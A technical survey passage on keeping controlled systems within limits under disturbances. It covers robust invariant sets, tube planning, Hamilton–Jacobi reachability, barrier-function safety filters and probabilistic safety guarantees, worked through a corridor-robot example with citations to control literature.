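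Computing the largest safe set also gives, for each state in it, a list of inputs that keep the next state inside the set. Any policy that always picks from the current state's list is safe, so the planner can choose the one that uses the fewest resources or is smoothest.

If the remaining set becomes empty, no policy can keep the system within its limits forever against every disturbance in W, whatever the starting state. The planner then has to change the problem, for example by strengthening the actuators, loosening the limits or shrinking W.

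With finitely many states and inputs, the procedure always finishes, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. With continuous states, it may never finish and only approach a limit. Bertsekas proved that this limit is the largest safe set if the allowed region and the set of inputs are closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous and the disturbance adds to the next state. Without such conditions, a state can remain after every round and still be unsafe. For example, a pilot who can load any amount of fuel before take-off but can't refuel in the air can load enough to fly for any given number of hours, but no load keeps the plane up forever. Bertsekas constructed a numerical example of the same problem.

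Even when the procedure converges, it may never finish. Rungger and Tabuada work through a linear system with two state variables, the second of which must be at least 26. Successive rounds raise this minimum to 26.33, 26.44 and 26.48, and it approaches 26.5 without reaching it. A planner who stops early has a slightly oversized set that includes some unsafe states.

One remedy is to run the procedure with disturbances that are larger than the real ones by a small margin ρ. After finitely many rounds, a round will shrink the set by no more than ρ. If the sets are convex, the set at that point is safe against the real disturbances, because the extra margin covers the remaining shrinkage. This set leaves out a thin strip of the true safe set.

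The main obstacle is the number of state variables. A grid with 1,000 points per variable has a billion points for three variables, and each further variable multiplies that by 1,000. Rungger and Tabuada instead describe the sets by their flat faces. The number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, though it did not in their tests on a rotorcraft model with four state variables and up to ten obstacles. For linear systems, Bertsekas also showed how to compute safe sets in the shape of ellipsoids. An ellipsoid takes little memory for any number of variables, but it may leave out much of the real safe set if that set has a very different shape.

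Finding a safe set can be much faster in a monotone system, where a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. The braking car is monotone if its state is its position and speed, so being further along or going faster never helps it stop in time. For each speed, the computer then needs to find only the last position from which the car can still stop. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, use this to replace the search over all cells with a binary search in each column of the grid. They computed safe sets on three-dimensional grids with 10⁹ cells in under 50 milliseconds and with 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes. This is fast enough to recompute the set while the system is running, though the number of columns still grows exponentially with the dimension.

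### How much room does a fixed controller need?

The robot in the corridor has a fixed policy, which steers away half of its error at every step. Suppose that every push is at most w̄ in size. Starting from the centre line, the error is at most w̄ after one step, 1.5w̄ after two and 1.75w̄ after three. In general it stays below

w̄ (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2w̄.

An error of 2w̄ shrinks to w̄, and the next push adds at most w̄, so the error never leaves the interval from −2w̄ to 2w̄. No smaller interval works, because repeated pushes of w̄ in the same direction bring the error arbitrarily close to 2w̄.

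With a bound of 0.3 m, the interval reaches 0.6 m from the centre line and doesn't fit between walls at 0.5 m. Three pushes of 0.3 m to the same side produce errors of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 m, and the last is a collision. With a bound of 0.25 m, the interval reaches exactly 0.5 m and just fits.

The backward procedure gives the same result for this policy. For pushes of up to 0.3 m, the first round cuts the half-width of the remaining set from 0.5 m to 0.4 m, the second cuts it to 0.2 m, and the third leaves nothing. For pushes of up to 0.25 m, the first round deletes nothing, so the whole corridor is safe.

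The largest safe set shows where the robot can start. With pushes of up to 0.1 m, it can start anywhere in the corridor, up to 0.5 m from the centre line, and never touch a wall. The smallest set that traps the error shows how much room the robot needs once it is on the centre line, which is only 0.2 m on either side.

The 0.25 m limit also comes from this policy, not from the robot itself. If the robot corrected its whole error at every step, its error would equal the latest push, so it could withstand pushes of 0.3 m. A search over all policies would have found that better policy.

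With several state variables, the smallest set is a sum of infinitely many sets: the disturbance set, what remains of it after one step of control, what remains after two steps, and so on. This sum rarely has a finite description, so engineers use a slightly larger set that the error also cannot leave. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) finds one with flat faces by solving a single linear program.

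### Tubes around a planned path

A planner can plan a nominal path as if there were no disturbances, while a fixed controller corrects deviations from that path. The deviation never leaves the smallest set, so the real system stays inside a tube around the nominal path, with that set as its cross-section. The planner can therefore tighten the constraints again, using the size of the set as the margin instead of a number of standard deviations.

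For pushes of up to 0.1 m, the robot's tube reaches 0.2 m to each side, so the nominal path can stray up to 0.3 m from the centre line. The planner must also reserve 0.1 m of steering per step for corrections. Luders (2014), in *Robust Sampling-based Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Uncertain Environments*, tightened the limits in this way in a planner that grows a tree of possible paths among obstacles, and used chance constraints where the uncertainty was large or unbounded.

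Once the tube is known, planning with it costs about the same as planning without disturbances. The expensive part is the set that defines it. Schildbach (2025), in *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems*, puts the practical limit of the usual methods at about five state variables. (MPC, model predictive control, means replanning at every step; planners of this kind often also use a safe set as the end point of each plan.)

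Schildbach's own method avoids the set by choosing corrections that cancel each disturbance completely within a fixed number of steps. The margins grow over those steps and then stop growing, so the planner can add them up. The simplest case is a robot that steers away its whole error, which cancels each push one step later. Its margin is w̄ instead of 2w̄, and its largest correction is no bigger than before.

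On a laptop, preparation for random linear systems with 1,200 state variables took 211 seconds with 300 inputs and 2,065 seconds with ten. With only five inputs, the equations became too ill-conditioned to solve. The study did not measure how well the controllers performed. The method requires every nominal plan to end exactly at the target state, which makes it somewhat more restrictive than ordinary tubes over the same horizon.

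### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The backward procedure only sorts states into those that survive and those that don't. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives each state a number instead. Let g(x) be the margin by which state x keeps the limits, negative if it breaks them. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs over the whole horizon if the planner steers as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. States with a positive value are safe over that horizon. In discrete time, with K as the last step, the values follow from

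V(x, K) = g(x)

V(x, k) = min( g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k+1) ).

If g is the car's distance to the wall, the value is d − v²/5, the distance left after the car stops. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, the value is −20 m, so the car would need another 20 m to stop.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation that describes how the outcome of a game between the controller and the disturbance changes with the time remaining. One player acts to raise V and the other acts to lower it. Unlike a tube, this approach handles strongly nonlinear systems, and it doesn't need a fixed controller because the slope of V determines the best input at each state.

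The classical solvers use a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) solved a pursuit between two aircraft with three state variables on a grid of 81³ points (about half a million). The same resolution for a quadrotor with 13 state variables would require more than 10²⁴ points.

Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to represent V. They train the network to satisfy the equation at millions of sampled states, so they don't need a grid. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports close agreement with reference solutions on problems with 2 to 50 dimensions. Feng, Sahin and colleagues went up to 80 dimensions in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026).

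The network's learned values are never exact. A value that is too low can exclude a safe state from the set, but one that is too high can include an unsafe state, which is much worse. DeepReach, the best-known method of this kind, penalises both errors equally. Givens and colleagues instead trained the network to output values slightly below the true ones, by a margin they can set. In a version of the aircraft pursuit with six state variables, DeepReach classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for the new method. The share of safe states classified as unsafe rose from 0.32% to 0.65%.

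Givens and colleagues prove that the function their network is trained to approximate never classifies an unsafe state as safe. But at 1% to 3% of sampled states, the trained network violated the inequality on which the proof depends. Feng and colleagues also check their sets by sampling. In their test with two cars at a bottleneck, 286 of 100,000 simulated runs failed, and they certified with very high confidence that the failure rate was at most 1%. This is useful evidence about randomly drawn starting states, but weaker than the original guarantee, which covered every state and every disturbance.

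### Barrier functions and safety filters

Engineers often have a controller, such as a neural network or a human driver, that works well but has no safety guarantee. A safety filter passes on each of the controller's inputs unless it would be dangerous, in which case the filter substitutes a safe one.

A barrier function h can decide when to intervene, just as it can check a plan between time steps. It is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside the allowed region. At each step, the filter accepts an input u only if

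h( f(x, u, w) ) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) for every w in W,

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. A smaller γ limits how fast the system may approach the edge, so the filter intervenes earlier. Among the acceptable inputs, the filter picks the one closest to what the original controller wanted. (A related condition on the expected value of h can bound the probability of leaving the set when disturbances are unbounded.)

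For example, a robot might steer freely and face pushes of up to 0.25 m, with h = 0.5 − |e|. With γ = 1, the filter allows any steering that would put the robot within 0.25 m of the centre line if there were no push. If the original controller aims for 0.4 m from the line, the filter changes the target to 0.25 m.

The filter needs a valid h, and an obvious choice may not be valid. For the car, the distance to the wall fails because at high speed no braking can keep it positive. The function d − v²/5 works because it accounts for speed. Once h is given, the filter solves only a small problem at each step, with the inputs as the unknowns, so the number of state variables has little effect on the computation. Most of the effort goes into finding h, which Givens and colleagues note someone must supply or learn beforehand. One option is to use a Hamilton–Jacobi value function.

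Feng and colleagues used a learned value function in this way on a simulated racing car. Its inputs were an overhead image of the track with more than 16,000 pixels, the car's speed and other measurements. The original controller, which they had deliberately tuned badly, crashed in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. With the filter, the car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds each, at an average speed of over 9 m/s. This is a clear improvement, but a true crash rate of a few per cent could produce the same result.

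Givens and colleagues used a simpler filter that takes over completely once the learned value drops to zero. In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, collisions fell from 15.5% of runs without a filter to 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with their method. Some of these runs may have started from states where no controller could have avoided a collision. But in the six-dimensional pursuit, they also started runs from states known to be safe, and their filter still allowed collisions in 7.8% of runs against the stronger of two simulated pursuers.

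### What the guarantee assumes

The disturbance bound has to be right. A bound of 0.25 m is 2.5 standard deviations of the robot's pushes, and about one push in 80 exceeds it. Bertsekas allows the disturbance set to depend on the current state and input, so a planner can, for example, assume more wheel slip at high speed. This describes the disturbance more tightly than one bound for all conditions, but the bound must still hold for every state and input.

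The model must also be accurate, or the disturbance set must include its errors. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the other slower than their filter assumed. The collision rate stayed level until the mismatch was about as large as the margin they had used in training, and then rose. With a larger margin, the filter tolerated more mismatch but rejected more safe states.

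The system also needs enough control authority to counter disturbances. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive formulas for a disturbance size beyond which no policy can keep a linear system within its constraints. If the corridor robot could correct by up to 5 cm per step in addition to halving its offset, this disturbance limit would rise from 0.25 m to 0.30 m. A wider corridor would also raise the limit.

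More room may not help an unstable system. Suppose errors grow by 20% per step when nothing corrects them, and the robot can correct at most 0.3 m per step. A push of 0.25 m grows to 0.3 m by the next step, which the robot can just cancel. If larger pushes keep coming from the same side, the remaining error grows until the robot hits the wall, however far away it is.

Most of these methods assume that the controller knows the exact state. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) also covers measurements with bounded errors. Suppose the corridor robot's position reading can be off by up to 0.1 m. The robot corrects half of the tracking error it measures, so each correction can be wrong by up to 0.05 m, which has the same effect as adding up to 0.05 m to every push. The tracking error can then reach 2w̄ + 0.1 m, and the largest push that the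 corridor allows falls from 0.25 m to 0.2 m.

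## When does a worst-case set also bound the probability of violation?

The corridor robot stays between the walls as long as no push exceeds 0.25 m. About one push in 80 exceeds this bound, so most 100-step trips include at least one such push. The probability that every push on a trip stays within the bound is known, so the worst-case guarantee implies that the robot stays between the walls with at least that probability.

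### Covering enough of the disturbances

Let w stand for the whole sequence w(0), …, w(T−1), and let D be a set of sequences that contains w with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose a policy keeps the system in the allowed region A for every sequence in D. The trip is then safe whenever w lies in D, so

P( x(t) ∈ A for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ P( w ∈ D ) ≥ 1 − ε.

This is the joint chance constraint. The argument works for nonlinear systems and for disturbances that depend on each other. It doesn't need Boole's inequality, because D contains whole sequences. But it counts every sequence outside D as a violation, although many may be harmless.

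Planners often choose a set W for the disturbance at a single step, and let D contain the sequences that stay in W at all T steps. If the disturbances are independent and each lies in W with probability p, then D has probability p^T. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) uses an ellipsoid that holds a fraction p of the normal noise, and concludes that the state at a given step lies in the set computed for that step with probability at least p. This bound holds for one step if the state starts inside the previous step's set. To show by the same argument that a 50-step landing stays inside all its sets with probability 99%, p must be 99.98%.

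The converse also holds. For a given policy, let D* be the set of all sequences under which the policy breaks no limit. The policy is safe against everything in D* by definition, and if it meets the chance constraint, D* has probability at least 1 − ε. So a policy meets a joint chance constraint exactly when it is worst-case safe against some set with probability at least 1 − ε.

However, D* depends on the policy, so the planner doesn't know it before planning. A planner who fixes D in advance may choose a set that no policy can withstand, even if a policy could easily withstand another set of the same probability. Schaich and Cannon avoid fixing the set in advance for uncertain linear systems. They describe the disturbance set by a few parameters and choose these, subject to a minimum probability, to make the resulting invariant set as large as possible.

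### When the allowed probability goes to zero

If a policy meets the chance constraint for every ε above zero, its probability of a safe trip is 1. This is almost the same as worst-case safety over the support of w, which is the smallest closed set that contains w with probability 1.

If a policy is safe for every sequence in the support, it is safe with probability 1, by the covering argument with the support as D. The converse holds if D* is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary, because a closed set of probability 1 must contain the support. D* is closed if the allowed region is closed and each state depends continuously on the disturbances before it. If D* is not closed, a policy that is safe with probability 1 may still break a limit on some sequences in the support whose total probability is zero. For example, a push drawn uniformly between −0.5 m and 0.5 m has probability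 zero of being exactly 0.5 m. A robot that must stay strictly less than 0.5 m from the centre line for one step is then safe with probability 1, but not in the worst case over the support, which includes 0.5 m.

Normal noise can take any sequence of values, so no policy can keep the robot between the walls with probability 1. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* that guaranteeing a limit with certainty generally requires bounded disturbances.

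### Protection without coverage

When ε > 0, covering 1 − ε of the disturbances can be far more than a plan needs. Suppose w has ten independent standard normal components, and the plan must satisfy one linear limit a·w ≤ b with probability 95%, where a has length 1. Then a·w is also standard normal, so b = 1.645 is enough.

A planner who guards against every w in a ball of radius r needs a margin of b = r, because the worst w in the ball points directly toward the limit. A ball that contains the noise with 95% probability has radius 4.28, so guarding against the whole ball makes the margin 2.6 times as large as it needs to be. A ball of radius 1.645 gives exactly the right margin, even though it contains the noise with a probability of only about 1.2%.

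The small ball works because the limit depends on only one direction of w. A typical w has a length of about 3, but most of that length is parallel to the limit and doesn't affect whether w violates it. The vectors that don't cause a violation form a half-space containing 95% of the noise, almost all of it outside the small ball. Hewing and Zeilinger use this for single limits by tightening each limit by a set that can be unbounded in every direction the limit doesn't restrict.

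More limits require a larger margin. If each of the ten components has an upper and a lower limit, and all 20 limits must hold together with probability 95%, the margin is 2.80. It reaches 4.28 only if every direction has a limit.

Researchers in robust optimisation, the study of worst-case versions of optimisation problems, have used this gap systematically. Around 2000, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski studied a linear limit with many independent disturbances, each distributed symmetrically between −1 and 1. They showed that the limit holds with probability at least 1 − ε if it holds for every combination of disturbances in a ball whose radius is the factor from the Bernstein approximation, which is 2.45 for ε = 5%.

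Now let each of ten disturbances be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every possible vector of disturbances has length √10 ≈ 3.16, so the ball of radius 2.45 contains none of them. A plan that stays within the limit for every vector in the ball still has at least a 95% probability of staying within it under the actual disturbances.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a different set in 2004. Their planner guards against any Γ of the n disturbances taking their worst values at once, while the others stay at zero. The probability of breaking the limit is then at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). With 100 disturbances and ε = 5%, Γ is about 24.5, so the plan allows for about a quarter of them. This is enough even if every disturbance is always +1 or −1, because they rarely all push towards the limit and most of their effect cancels. The set has flat faces, so a linear program stays linear, whereas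 the ball turns it into a second-order cone problem.

Both results concern one limit at a time, so a planner with several limits still has to divide ε among them.

### Invariant sets for linear systems

A set that covers whole sequences of disturbances must grow with the length of the trip. For linear systems, *On a Correspondence between Probabilistic and Robust Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (Hewing, Carron and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to use a disturbance set that covers only a single step, however long the trip. The resulting bound on the probability of violation applies to each time separately.

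They look for a probabilistic invariant set. If the state starts in such a set S, then at each later time t it is in S with probability at least 1 − ε. Take a linear system under a fixed linear policy, x(t+1) = M x(t) + w(t), where M is the matrix F + GK from before and the disturbances are independent with mean zero and covariance Q. Define an ellipsoid of disturbances with the shape of the covariance:

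E = { w : wᵀQ⁻¹w ≤ c }.

With n state variables, c = n/ε is large enough for any distribution, by the multidimensional Chebyshev inequality. For normal disturbances, c can be the 1 − ε quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. With two state variables and ε = 5%, these values of c are 40 and 5.99, so not knowing the distribution makes the ellipsoid 2.6 times as wide.

If S is a worst-case invariant set for the disturbances in E, then it is also a probabilistic invariant set with probability 1 − ε.

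To prove it, let X(t) be the ellipsoid around the mean of x(t), with the same c and with the state's covariance Σ(t) in place of Q. It contains the state with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is enough to show that X(t) never leaves S. In one dimension, let σ be the standard deviation of the state, q that of the disturbance and m the factor in place of M. The half-width of X(t+1) is then

√c · √(m²σ² + q²) ≤ √c · ( |m|σ + q ).

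The right-hand side is the half-width when the worst state in X(t) combines with the worst disturbance in E. *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance* (Fiacchini and Alamo, 2020) proves the same inclusion for ellipsoids in any number of dimensions. The system can therefore reach every point in X(t+1) from X(t) with a disturbance in E. If X(t) lies in S, worst-case invariance means that X(t+1) does too. X(0) is a single point in S, so X(t) lies in S at every later time.

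Hewing and colleagues show that the correspondence also holds for common box-shaped regions. It doesn't hold for every set that contains the disturbance with probability 1 − ε. Suppose each push on the robot is zero with probability 99% and otherwise 1 m to the left or right. The set {0} contains 99% of the pushes, and a robot on the centre line stays there if every push is zero. But after the first nonzero push, the error halves at each step without reaching zero, so the probability that the robot is still on the line after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

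Replacing {0} with a tiny interval doesn't help. The interval of ±2 mm around the centre line is invariant under pushes of up to 1 mm, but each push of 1 m keeps the robot outside it for nine steps, so in the long run the robot is inside only about 91% of the time. The covariance rules out such sets because it depends on the size of the rare pushes. The standard deviation here is 0.1 m, so with c = 1/0.01 = 100, E extends 1 m to each side and includes every push.

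*Probabilistic Invariance for Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Griffioen, Devonport and Arcak, 2023) omits this condition. It restates the correspondence for any ellipsoid around zero that contains the disturbance with sufficient probability, a claim to which the 1 mm interval is a counterexample. *Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) restores the covariance and gives a full proof.

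The 2024 version also covers noise that depends on the state, if its mean is zero in every state and its covariance never exceeds a known bound. This matters for models learned from data, whose uncertainty is larger in states where data is scarce. The system can also have a bounded disturbance whose distribution is unknown. S must then be invariant against this disturbance and the noise ellipsoid together, so one set combines a worst-case assumption with a probabilistic one.

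Disturbances often persist from one step to the next, as gusts do. Fiacchini and Alamo handle this by replacing Q with a larger matrix that includes the correlation between each new disturbance and the error left by earlier ones. If the correlation between pushes on the robot is 0.8 from one step to the next and falls by the same factor with every further step, this replacement raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.0233 and makes the invariant set about 53% wider.

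The policy must also stay linear, and it doesn't if steering has a maximum. Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2025), in *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances*, find sets for this case by bounding how fast the error shrinks, whether or not the steering is at its maximum. Their method assumes that errors would die out even without control, but the corridor robot's errors wouldn't.

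### Each time separately

Like an individual chance constraint, a probabilistic invariant set barely limits the risk over a whole trip. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, therefore use a stricter definition, which requires that from any state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside for all N steps with at least the stated probability. Their infinite-horizon version requires the state to stay inside forever, and they show that a set of this kind always contains a worst-case safe set.

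The each-time guarantee can still be very cautious. Griffioen and colleagues tested their 2023 method on a model of three water tanks at a wine estate in the south of England. They computed a set that should contain the water levels at least 50% of the time. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 seconds each, the levels were inside it 99.98% of the time.

### How much does the robot lose?

Each push stays within 0.25 m with probability 98.76%, so all 100 do with probability 0.9876¹⁰⁰, or about 29%. With a worst-case planner, the covering argument therefore guarantees the robot only about a 29% chance of a safe trip.

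The correspondence doesn't give a better result for the whole trip. The corridor is invariant against pushes of up to 0.25 m, so it is a probabilistic invariant set with probability 98.76% at each step. Adding up the remaining 1.24% over 100 steps gives more than 100%, so the sum doesn't usefully bound the probability of a violation during the trip.

Using the distribution of the error itself gives a much better bound. The earlier calculation did this with Boole's inequality, and it guarantees a safe trip with probability at least 99.85%. Both calculations use the same robot, policy and pushes.

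In the worst case, all pushes go the same way and their effects add up to twice the largest push. Independent pushes partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their combined effect is 1.155 times that of one push. The worst-case set is therefore √3 ≈ 1.73 times as wide as it needs to be for a given probability at each step. For a policy that leaves a fraction m of the error after each step, this factor is √((1 + m)/(1 − m)). A robot that corrects a twentieth of its error per step has m = 0.95 and a factor of 6.2.

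We can also compare the methods by the minimum corridor width at which each can certify a 99% probability of a safe trip under the robot's usual policy.

| What the planner bounds | Necessary distance from centre line to wall |
|---|---|
| The error at each step, with Boole's inequality | 0.45 m |
| The size of each push | 0.78 m |
| The whole sequence of 100 pushes, by a ball | 1.35 m |

The ball does worst because it has to contain 99% of the noise in 100 dimensions, which takes a radius of 11.7 standard deviations. It therefore includes noise sequences that put all 11.7 standard deviations into the few pushes before one step, whereas real noise is spread over the whole trip.

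The narrower corridor depends on the pushes being independent. If the robot instead gets the same push at every step of a trip, perhaps because the floor slopes, the error approaches twice the push, and the trip is safe exactly when the push is at most 0.25 m. If this push varies between trips with the usual standard deviation of 0.1 m, a trip is safe with probability 98.76%, which is what the covering argument certifies for these pushes. A planner who wrongly assumed independence would still promise 99.85%, and trips would fail about eight times as often as promised.

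### Finding the disturbance set from samples

So far the planner has known the distribution, or at least its mean and covariance. In 2014, Kostas Margellos, Paul Goulart and John Lygeros described a method that needs only samples of the disturbance. The planner draws many disturbance sequences, finds the smallest box that contains them all, and solves the worst-case problem over that box. With enough samples, the box contains at least 1 − ε of the disturbance's probability, except with a probability of at most β that the samples give a box that covers less. When the box covers enough, the plan violates the constraints with probability at most ε, because it satisfies them for every sequence in the box.

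The planner fixes the box before looking for a plan, so any plan that is safe against the whole box has the guarantee, even if the problem is non-convex and the solver stops at a mediocre solution. The number of samples needed depends on the number of sides of the box, not on the number of decisions in the plan. If the planner instead required the plan to work only for the samples, the optimiser would fit the plan to them, and the plan might fail on slightly different disturbances.

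The method is also conservative, because its set must cover nearly all the push sequences. A box that holds 99% of the robot's push sequences must include pushes of about 0.39 m at every step, and the policy can't keep the robot in its corridor under such pushes. A planner who has already fixed a linear policy can do better by sampling the deviations from the planned path, which don't depend on where the path goes. A box of deviations that holds 99% of trips needs to reach only about 0.45 m from the path, so it fits between the walls. Hewing (2020), in *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, also uses sampled scenarios to build the sets that a planner uses to tighten its limits.

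*Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (Wang, Hoang and Gros, 2024) also chooses a disturbance set first and then solves a worst-case problem, but it uses a known mean and covariance instead of samples. The disturbance set is the ellipsoid with c = n/ε, centred on the mean, which need not be zero. A linear program then finds the smallest invariant set whose flat faces point in directions chosen in advance. As in other tube methods, the planner tightens the limits by this set, and each planning problem is then a standard quadratic program.

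The guarantee holds for every distribution with the given mean and covariance, which makes the set conservative. For the robot, with a 1% probability of violation at each step, the ellipsoid allows pushes of up to 1 m, and the invariant set extends 2 m to each side of the path. If the pushes are known to be normally distributed, the set shrinks to 0.52 m to each side, which is still slightly too wide for the corridor. Computing the bound directly from the error's distribution gives 0.30 m.

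Li, Li and He (2021), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties*, reduce the margins for the early steps, when few disturbances have added up. Their formula for normal noise gives an interval that is too narrow. It extends Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) standard deviations on each side, which leaves out a probability of ε on each side. An interval meant to hold 99% of the noise therefore holds only 98%.

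## How long can a system stay safe when disturbances have no bound?

The corridor robot has a 99.85% chance of finishing a 100-step trip without touching a wall, but if it never stops driving, it will touch one eventually. With the walls 4.33 standard deviations from the centre line, it touches a wall about 15 times in a million steps on average, and the first touch comes after roughly 67,000 steps on average.

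Better steering only delays a collision. If the robot steers all the way back to the centre line at every step, it touches a wall only when a single push exceeds 0.5 m, which happens about once in 1.7 million steps. No policy can last longer on average, because each push comes after the steering and the centre line is the safest place to be pushed from. Moving the walls from 0.5 m to 0.6 m from the centre line would raise the average to about 500 million steps.

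### When exit is certain

Suppose there is a number p > 0 such that, from every state in the allowed region and for every permitted input, the next state lies outside the region with probability at least p, whatever happened before. Then the probability of surviving one step is at most 1 − p, and

P( x(t) ∈ A for all t = 1, …, T ) ≤ (1 − p)^T.

The probability of staying safe for T steps goes to zero as T grows, so the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 under any policy. For the corridor robot, p is about 6 in 10 million. The argument also works if, from every state, the system has probability at least p of leaving within some fixed number of steps. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) cite this kind of constant risk as their reason for studying only finite horizons.

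The same p has to work for every state, and it may not if the noise fades near a resting point. Imagine a robot whose wheels slip in proportion to how hard it steers, so that its error follows

e(t+1) = (0.5 + v(t)) e(t),

where v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The noise v has no bound, and from any point off the centre line the robot could hit a wall at the next step. But the closer it gets to the line, the smaller that chance becomes. If it starts 0.1 m from the line, it stays in the corridor for ever with probability at least 96%, as a short proof below shows. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, write that a system with unbounded disturbances always leaves in finite time, which is too broad for this reason.

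The condition can also fail when the allowed region is unbounded. For example, a drone that must stay above a minimum height and climbs 5 cm per step on average tends to move away from the limit. If it starts 0.5 m above the limit and the gusts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m per step, the probability that it ever drops below the limit is at most 0.7%.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, state that over an infinite horizon, either the allowed region has a part that the system never leaves once inside, or the probability of staying safe for ever is zero. This is true of the corridor, which has no such part, and of the slipping robot, for which the part is the centre line. It is false for the drone, which has no such part because a strong enough gust can bring it down from any height, but which still has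 a positive probability of staying safe for ever. The drone is also a counterexample to the result by Gao and colleagues that if a system can stay in a set for ever with positive probability, the set must contain a worst-case safe set. Both statements hold for closed and bounded regions if the dynamics are suitably continuous.

### From one step to the whole horizon

If a system can't be safe for ever, a planner can still ask for a small enough risk at each step. Suppose that, as long as the system has broken no limit, the probability of a violation at the next step is at most δ, whatever path led to the current state. The probability of surviving T steps is the probability of surviving the first, times that of surviving the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is at least 1 − δ, so

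P( x(t) ∈ A for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ (1 − δ)^T.

The steps don't have to be independent. For a 1% limit over 1,000 steps, δ must be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 1 in 100,000. Boole's inequality gives almost the same number.

This requirement is stronger than an individual chance constraint, which averages over all paths from the start, because it must hold whatever path the robot has taken, even one that has brought it right to the wall. Under the usual policy, which halves the error, a robot in that position touches the wall at the next step with probability 0.62%, so δ is 0.62% and the rule guarantees only a 54% chance of a safe 100-step trip. The actual chance is 99.85%, because the robot is almost never near the wall. If the robot instead cancels its whole error at each step, the risk is the same from every position and the rule gives the exact probability.

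### Barrier functions that hold on average

A planner can give the robot credit for usually being near the centre by using a function B that is small in comfortable states and large in dangerous ones. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every state outside the allowed region
- E[ B(f(x, π(x), w)) ] ≤ B(x) + c for every state in the allowed region, where c ≥ 0.

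The probability of a violation within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT. When c = 0, B is a supermartingale, meaning its expected value never rises.

To prove the bound for c = 0, suppose we stop the system at its first violation, or at step T if there is none, and let B* be the value of B at that moment. No step before the stop raises the expected value of B, so E[B*] ≤ B(x₀). B* is at least 1 on every trip with a violation and at least 0 on all others, so the probability of a violation is at most E[B*], and therefore at most B(x₀). This bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for ever. When c is positive, each step adds at most c to the expected value, which gives the term cT.

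For the slipping robot, we can use B = 4e², which reaches 1 at the walls. The expected value of (0.5 + v)² is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so B halves on average at every step. At e = 0.1 m, B is 0.04, so the probability of ever touching a wall is at most 4%. For the drone, we can use B = exp(−10h), where h is the height above the limit in metres. The effects of the climb and the gusts on the expected value of B cancel exactly, so B stays constant on average. At h = 0.5 m, the probability of ever reaching the limit is therefore at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

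In the original corridor problem, the pushes don't fade, so c can't be zero, and whether the bound is useful depends on the choice of B. With B = 4e², B rises by 0.04 per step on average when the robot is on the centre line. Over 100 steps the bound is 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The steeper function B = exp(33(e² − 0.25)) has c = 0.000226 and gives a bound of 2.3%, which is still about fifteen times the true risk.

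The step function that is 0 inside the allowed region and 1 outside can be a poor choice of B, even though it overstates nothing, because c has to cover the worst state, which for a step function is right at the edge. Laurenti and Lahijanian show this with a random walk that starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, with normal steps of standard deviation 0.1. A walk at the edge leaves on the next step with probability one half, so the step function guarantees nothing. A fourth-degree polynomial found by convex optimisation guarantees safety with probability at least 82.75%, while the true probability is above 98%.

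Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, trace the method to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012. Such conditions usually give only an upper bound on the risk, so a high bound may mean that the policy is dangerous or just that the barrier function B was badly chosen. Xue and colleagues reverse the inequalities to get an upper bound on the probability of safety. Their version doesn't need a bounded B, which matters because polynomials, the easiest functions to search over, are unbounded on an unbounded region.

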